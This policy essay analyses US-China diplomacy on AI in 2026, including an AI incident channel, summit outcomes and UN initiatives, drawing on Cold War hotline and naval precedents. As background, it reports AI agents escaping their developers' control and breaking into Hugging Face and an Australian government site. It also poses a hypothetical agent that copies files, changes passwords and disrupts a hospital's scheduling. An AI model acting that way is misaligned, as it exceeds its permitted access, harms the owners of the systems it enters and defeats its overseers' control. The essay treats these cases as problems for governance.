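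During the June 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged about 20 messages over the hotline. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going to investigate, so that Soviet forces would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance.

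The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and barred them from aiming weapons at passing ships. Each navy had to give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and report collisions through its naval attachés. Officers from both navies met every year to review recent incidents. The agreement set no fixed minimum distances between ships, which Soviet negotiators had wanted but the Americans refused.

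Serious incidents fell from roughly 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s, although neither navy gave up a ship or stopped shadowing the other. The agreement couldn't prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied their right to pass through its territorial waters.

The United States and China signed a looser agreement in 1998, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces discuss safety at sea. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend drawing on it for a standing dialogue about AI. They think such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

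The record with China is less encouraging than the Soviet one. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials complained that for hours nobody senior in Beijing would take their calls. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and resumed them only in 2024. It also declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have argued that American forces could best avoid incidents by staying away from China's coast, and that safety rules only make it easier for them to come close. They have less reason to object to a channel about escaped AI agents, which could come from either country. But if Beijing treats contact as a favour to withdraw when relations are bad,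 the channel could be unavailable when both sides need it most.

### From Geneva to the September summit

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's technology and national security director and a State Department envoy led the US delegation, and a foreign ministry department led the Chinese one (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

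In August 2024 a Chinese press release pointed to a second round of the Geneva talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the new talks began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It set up no inspections and probably required little change from either side, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

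Presidents Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. By September several AI agents had escaped their developers' control, which gave the talks a practical problem to address. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official meeting of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where they agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent said the next step was to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no government.

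Trump wanted little more than this. Before he met Xi in Washington that week, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed China agreed. Xi instead spoke of a responsibility to keep AI always under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Each government then published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

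| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Both agree to establish one for AI incidents |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention |

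The two versions match so closely that officials had probably agreed on the wording. They differ slightly on the date and also on the name that Trump prefers, though the name has no practical effect. Neither version includes any limit on AI.

The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that both governments announced faster work on the memorandum. It could overlap with the AI channel, because either could cover an AI agent loose in a military network.

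Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda. He said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. But he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said the governments were still establishing the channel, seven weeks after they had agreed to create it.

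On 16 November, three days before the next summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions with the rule on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but was ordering few. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own.

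Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

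A drone that chooses and attacks a truck by itself would break the version of the rule that covers "any" military decision, but probably not the version that covers "major" actions. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons, because a person who approves a hundred targets a minute is involved in every decision but controls few of them.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026). This was a proposal, and it didn't mention weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence but describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).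 The American and Chinese accounts are compatible, since Xi may have agreed to more than his officials published. But the agreement on military decisions rests on Bessent's word, and outsiders can't hold China to a promise it hasn't published.

The summit seems to have produced no joint American-Chinese text on AI. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes the leaders' joint declaration with Vladimir Putin as covering UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war.

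It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Straits Times reports that the new Board of Trade, which the two governments set up in the same series of summits, met by video on 13 November, but its account of the Shenzhen summit mentions no meeting on AI. Officials may have met without announcing it. The Korea Times had read the September wording as a reference to the leaders' own meeting. If that reading is right, the leaders' conversation was the November round.

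At the same summit Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said, on 20 November, that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details. He appears to object less to an arrangement between the two leading countries than to rules made by many. The smaller states that China is trying to attract to its own AI organisation might think such an arrangement serves them poorly.

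For now, Beijing seems to be keeping the chip dispute separate from its AI dialogue with the United States. Its account of the Shenzhen meeting left out the dispute and called for more coordination on AI safety. China could have suspended the dialogue over the chip rule, as it suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

### An agent in a hospital network

The hardest part of setting up the channel is still ahead. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu during a training exercise. It copies files, changes some passwords and begins to slow the system that schedules operations.

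Washington can't warn other governments about an AI incident until it learns of the incident itself. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not notice what its own agents were doing until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A company has reason to delay a report that could expose it to lawsuits and official investigations. Bessent argues that developers should be liable for what their agents do. Liability would encourage developers to prevent accidents, but it might also discourage them from reporting the ones that happen. A reporting law would therefore have to punish concealing an accident more severely than the accident itself.

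If the company does report the break-in, American officials have to decide whether it is an "incident". Stan points out that the American fact sheet doesn't define the word, and neither government has defined it elsewhere. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The Chengdu case is an accident, but officials may not know that on the first day, so a definition that required them to establish the cause would delay the warning. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents by covering accidental, unauthorised "or any other unexplained" incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Similar wording for AI would let officials send a warning first and investigate afterwards.

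They also need a threshold. Triolo expects that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the Chengdu case, Triolo's threshold would require a call when the agent gained access, while Chan's might not require one until doctors had to cancel operations. A low threshold gives the hospital more time, but officials could start to ignore the notices if agents break into foreign systems every week. The two governments could use both thresholds, sending a routine written notice for any unauthorised access and calling immediately if the system affects people's safety.

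The American officials then have to reach someone in Beijing. The White House, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry ran the talks in 2024, but Bessent and He, who both mainly handle economic policy, ran them in 2026. A hospital's managers in Chengdu would not ordinarily call either of them. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the United States, CAISI would be an obvious candidate. Sisson adds that news of an incident in a nuclear command system should reach both leaders quickly, so the technical staff would need a way to pass a call on to them at night. The hotline's operators sent each other test messages every hour, and staff on an AI channel could test it the same way.

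To stop the agent, the hospital needs the message to say which machines the agent is using, which passwords it has taken and how it got in. Suppose it got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software. If Washington described the flaw, it would help the hospital but also give Chinese hackers a new tool, and it might close off a route that American spies were using. A full account could also reveal how the company trains and monitors its agents. China would hesitate too, because the Americans might ask for the hospital's records to trace what the agent did, and these would show how the network is built. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could start with a short message that lists the affected systems and immediate steps for containing the agent, and explain later how it got in. This would give away little, as did the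 use of commercial encryption machines for the hotline.

Finally, Beijing has to decide whether to believe the message. A Tsinghua University scholar whose views appear in AI Safety in China warns that others could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much timing matters. Suppose Chinese officials who find an American agent in the hospital would put the chance of a deliberate attack at 60%. They believe that after a real accident, Washington would warn them before they noticed anything in 80% of cases, but that a deliberate attacker would do so only 10% of the time, because it would spoil the attack. The chance that an attack is deliberate after an early warning is then

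(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 16%

If they find the agent before receiving any warning, the same reasoning raises their estimate to about 87%. An explanation given only after they complain doesn't change that estimate if an attacker would offer the same excuse.

Now suppose American companies notice so few accidents that Washington can give an early warning in only 20% of cases. If Beijing knows this, it learns little from silence, and its estimate that an accident is an attack rises only from 60%, the figure without a channel, to about 63%. But if it still believes Washington can warn it in 80% of cases, it will be 87% sure that an ordinary accident is an attack. A channel can therefore make misunderstandings worse if the governments set it up before their companies can detect what their agents are doing. To avoid this, each government would have to tell the other honestly how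 much it can detect.

Open-weight models complicate every step. If someone in a third country runs a Chinese model as an agent and it breaks into an American hospital's computers, the Chinese developer may not know, and the Chinese government can't shut it down. The two governments would have to agree whether notice must come from the country where the developer is based, the country where the agent runs, or any government that learns of the break-in. The last rule would produce the most warnings, but a government might have to reveal that it had been watching someone else's computers.

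The 1972 naval agreement worked partly because the same professionals met every year to review particular cases. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits are valuable if they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. An annual review of AI incidents would be a modest institution of this kind, and both sides could use it to learn from past emergencies. It would need staff whose jobs outlast one administration, which the Geneva talks lacked.

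### A beginning or a ceiling

People who expect further agreements can point to the Cold War. The hotline agreement of June 1963 preceded the partial ban on nuclear tests by less than two months, and the two superpowers signed the naval agreement the day before SALT I. But negotiators had been working on both treaties for years, so the smaller agreements probably did not cause the larger ones. More likely, better relations made both the smaller and the larger agreements possible.

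A working AI channel could still help the two governments work toward limits. Officials would build a shared list of what AI systems do when they go wrong, and would find out whether the other side keeps small promises. Starting with small promises is close to Jervis's advice to break one large exchange into many small ones. MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty also puts secure channels and notices of large training runs before binding limits. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation. Teng, a Chinese commentator quoted by China Daily, compares AI talks to Washington and Moscow's cooperation on nuclear risks, and calls such cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

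Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes neither country has much reason to accept limits, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to think it can catch up. Trump's remark after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins" supports this view. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan also supports it in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), where he judges that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A channel might reduce the pressure for limits, because leaders could tell worried voters that they had dealt with the danger.

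McGuire's reading fits the evidence better so far. The governments have agreed on a dialogue, a channel and a general preference for human control without giving anything up. In the worked example, a promise to warn about accidents barely changes what either side gains by racing. Notices of planned training runs would be better evidence of a first stage, because each government would be telling its rival something about its capabilities before anything had gone wrong.

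## Companies, legislatures and other states

Presidents Trump and Xi could agree on a limit on AI at their next summit and still fail to deliver it, because neither of them builds AI and Trump may need the consent of Congress. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with the legislators, officials and interest groups at home who can block the result. Putnam called the range of deals that could win approval at home a country's win-set. A deal can win approval in both countries only if their win-sets overlap.

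To take an invented example, suppose the only thing in dispute is how much of the American lead in AI a deal would preserve, on a scale from 0 to 100. Beijing would accept anything up to 60 and the American president anything from 40, so the two leaders could agree on any number between 40 and 60. But if the Senate would approve only deals that preserve at least 70, no treaty is possible. An offer of chips might make one possible by raising Beijing's limit to 75, unless the offer itself lost the treaty votes in the Senate. A milder constraint would help the president. If the Senate insisted on at least 55, every possible deal would lie between 55 and 60, and he could truthfully tell Beijing that the Senate would reject anything lower.

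Divisions at home can also make a deal easier. At the Bonn summit in 1978, the United States promised to let its domestic oil prices rise to the world level, and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. Some officials in each government already wanted what foreign governments were demanding, and Putnam thought they would have lost the argument without that outside pressure. A Chinese request for compulsory testing of AI models might similarly help American officials who want it.

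### Who can block a deal in Washington and Beijing

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had been the first leader to sign. Winning approval can also require concessions. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after President Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Senators might want faster permits for data centres in return for approving an AI treaty, and Beijing could see those permits as preparation for an AI race.

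Presidents have easier routes than a treaty. Bretton Woods needed only a simple majority in each house of Congress, and in 1945 it passed the House 345 to 18 and the Senate 61 to 16. A president can also make a political commitment without Congress, as Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a successor can abandon it just as easily. Trump's AI understandings with China are all political commitments of this kind. His term ends in January 2029, so a Chinese negotiator has little reason to concede much in return for a promise that may last two years.

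Industry can block a deal before it reaches a vote. A limit on frontier AI would cost a few companies a great deal and spread its benefits over everyone. In such cases, opponents usually organise better than supporters. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Investors who have paid for new data centres will resist a rule that leaves those centres half idle.

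China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but in practice it does not reject what the Communist Party's leaders have decided. Conflict is more likely between the leaders' own aims. Xi Jinping wants AI to stay under human control, but he also wants it to speed up growth and make China less dependent on the United States. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This may be too strong, since the Soviet Union refused inspectors for decades and then admitted them in the 1980s.

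Putnam noticed that a leader who is free of domestic pressure is in a weaker position when negotiating abroad, because he can't plausibly say that his legislature would never agree. Xi has this disadvantage, but it helps American negotiators less than it seems to, because opposition inside the Chinese system is hard to see. The army or a powerful ministry could obstruct a limit that Xi had sincerely accepted, and American officials would find it hard to tell this obstruction from bad faith on Xi's part.

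### Contractors, bankers and AI companies

In the early nuclear age, companies worked for the state. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the first American plutonium for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and a 1946 law gave the government ownership of all such material. Contractors could lobby for more weapons, but they had no other customers for warheads and had to follow any limit Washington agreed to.

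Bankers in 1944 were more independent. The American Bankers Association opposed the International Monetary Fund, and some prominent New York bankers wanted to stabilise the dollar and the pound before other currencies. The Treasury was able to override them partly because governments and central banks already had most of the figures on gold, trade and exchange rates that the plan required.

AI companies own their models, raise most of their money privately and know more about the technology than any regulator, but a government can still stop them. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic kept two models offline for 18 days after the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users. But a treaty needs continuing cooperation from developers, which a shutdown order can't secure.

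Several companies have offered some cooperation. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) says both men called for slower development. Neither promised to slow down by any particular amount. Later that month, Amodei said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), but Anthropic itself would decide how much was necessary.

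On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, as the Russian news report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) points out. On 9 November seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, signed a text in Paris in which they promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

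None of these promises lets a government punish a company that breaks it. A company that sees a competitor cheating can complain or speed up too, so developers doubt each other much as states do. American companies that agreed to slow down might also break competition law, so an industry slowdown would probably need the government's permission, even if it needed no treaty.

Protecting employees who warn about AI risks would help inspectors more, and some employees have asked for this. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share what they know. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried these employees did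 not involve breaking the law. They asked companies to let staff raise such concerns, in public if necessary, without retaliation. A treaty could make these requests binding.

### Self-interest and inside knowledge

Critics suspect that companies ask for rules that suit them. A compulsory test takes a larger share of a start-up's budget than of OpenAI's, and a slowdown favours whoever is ahead. Altman's record supports the suspicion. He proposed licences for powerful models to the US Senate in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

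Companies that oppose regulation have interests too. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which distributes open models. He told the UN Security Council in September that fear was a poor basis for decisions about AI and that open models were an important remedy for concentrated power. He had some evidence for this. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because American models had more restrictions, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

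A rule can suit a company and still be useful. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and in 1986 it backed international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year, and its effect on the ozone layer did not depend on DuPont's motives.

Governments would also need companies' knowledge to write a treaty, including which training runs are dangerous, what a model can do without its safeguards, and how often agents escape. Wilkinson and colleagues report that regulators mostly depend on developers' own accounts or on access that developers choose to give. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which they say is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

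Governments should therefore require companies to provide evidence but not let them judge it. They could require reports of large training runs and serious incidents, give independent evaluators full access, and protect employees who contradict the official account. A company's reaction to these duties would also be better evidence of its motives than its speeches are, because the duties would make the leading developers give up some secrecy without keeping anyone else out of the market.

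### What other states want

Most countries have no frontier AI developers, so they would lose little directly from a limit on building frontier systems. But accidents involving those systems can still harm them. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics site in June. An Australian review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data.

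The same countries want to use AI, and they fear that the United States and China will decide who gets it. Wilkinson and colleagues think this fear has made middle-sized powers less willing to accept strict rules. A country that depends on American models might not want to offend the US government, and might also suspect that a freeze would make its dependence permanent. Many governments therefore ask for both limits and access.

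States divided over civilian AI in late November 2026, when a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian resolution by 79 votes to 57. The resolution opposed the monopolisation of civilian AI by a few countries and corporations and called for wider access for developing countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to the Russian news agency TASS. Russian media report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47.

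The vote didn't simply divide supporters of UN action on AI from opponents. Norway voted against the draft two months after helping to launch a call for an international AI institution. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next UN talks on AI.

### The call from Finland and Norway

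On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. This is more cautious than the proposal for a global AI agency that many news outlets described. The signatories don't define the thresholds or mention the power to enter a data centre.

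They also ask companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluation. But the companies would write these protocols, and the text doesn't oblige any government to make them law. Third, they ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise, but they don't ask for a slowdown.

Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), although the text doesn't mention that agency. Stubb also favoured something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take it up, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.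 The British government, which will chair the G20 in 2027, has said AI will be central to its programme.

The 22 original signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, for which Ursula von der Leyen signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. None of the signatories represented the United States, China, Britain or France. Among the signatories' countries, the Netherlands matters most to a limit based on chips, because ASML is Dutch. The leaders of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not sign at the launch. The coalition can keep the idea of an institution under discussion and work out its design, but it can't yet offer either superpower anything in return for joining.

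### The Security Council and the scientific panel

Two days later the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI at a meeting that France had called. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for models and ways for states to verify the results. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and a common system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

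China's ambassador supported stronger rules and cross-border cooperation in emergencies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Michael Kratsios repeated the American objection to a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council. China and the United States can each veto a resolution, so the Council cannot impose anything on either of them. It could still endorse a deal they had already made, or apply it to other countries.

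Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel assesses evidence and has no power to inspect or regulate. In a brief on AI agents that September, it described the attack on Hugging Face as one of the clearest warnings so far of how people could lose control of AI. The panel would help most by narrowing the disagreement about how dangerous frontier AI is, since such a disagreement could block a deal by itself in the earlier worked example. But it can only persuade governments willing to listen, and it too depends on companies for much of its evidence.

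The UN's timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI development. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December 2026, and a larger Global Dialogue will follow in May 2027. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a worldwide framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

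### Does agreement need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits can overcome these obstacles. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They expect a crisis to help most if its harm is obvious, affects all the major powers alike, and falls in a field with respected experts and existing institutions. The financial crash of 2008 met these conditions, and governments responded with the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. During COVID-19, which did not meet them, governments argued about the virus's origin and competed for vaccines, and the agreement they eventually reached left important commitments non-binding.

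All their main cases are crises, so they can't show that governments would have done nothing without one. SALT I followed years of talks and rough equality in missiles, not a recent disaster. But the founding of the International Energy Agency fits their argument well. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands, and within three months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Sixteen importing countries set up the agency within the OECD in November 1974. They agreed to hold emergency stocks, reduce consumption in a shortage and share oil if supplies fell by 7%. Oil companies held much of the information about prices and shipments, so the members also promised to collect it from them.

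But the agency was made up of buyers that had suffered the same shock. The producers that caused it were not members, and France, which preferred to deal with them separately, joined only in 1992. Under a comparable AI agreement, countries would share warnings and software fixes after an attack by escaped agents. They could set that up without the consent of the states that build frontier AI, but it wouldn't limit what those states build.

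The atomic bomb is the harder case for the claim. After a single weapon destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, nobody could doubt the danger, but the shock also made the bomb more desirable. Two weeks later, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet one. The UN General Assembly used its first resolution, in January 1946, to set up a commission on atomic energy, but the Baruch Plan failed there.

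This outcome is consistent with the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues list, because the harm had fallen on Japan, and only one of the two main negotiators had the bomb. But it counts against the simpler hope that a terrible enough event will bring rivals together. The effect depends on what they learn from it. An accident that damaged both American and Chinese hospitals would make frontier AI look dangerous to own, but if one country used AI to cripple another's power grid, governments would learn how valuable such a weapon could be.

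A crisis can raise a government's estimate of the risk and weaken the people blocking a deal. In the Senate example, an accident might lower the share of the American lead that senators insist on from 70 to 50, which would make any treaty between 50 and 60 possible. But if an American company had caused the accident, Beijing might refuse to accept more than 45, and a treaty would again be impossible. After the crisis, the United States would still be ahead, hidden chips would be as hard to find as before, and published weights would still be on thousands of computers.

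The incidents of 2026 have been a mild version of this test. Since Chatham House published its paper in March, governments have responded to escaped agents with an incident channel, a Security Council meeting and several declarations, but the United States and China have not accepted any binding limit. The incidents probably did too little damage for the lack of a binding limit to refute the paper.

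Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements before a crisis, because attention fades quickly afterwards. For example, an American-led draft on a group of refrigerants that warm the climate was ready years before governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down. For AI, MIRI has written a detailed treaty, but neither superpower would sign it today. The call from Finland and Norway is easy to sign because it leaves the thresholds, inspections and penalties for later. Someone would still have to draft an agreement that is more specific than the call and more acceptable to the superpowers than MIRI's treaty.
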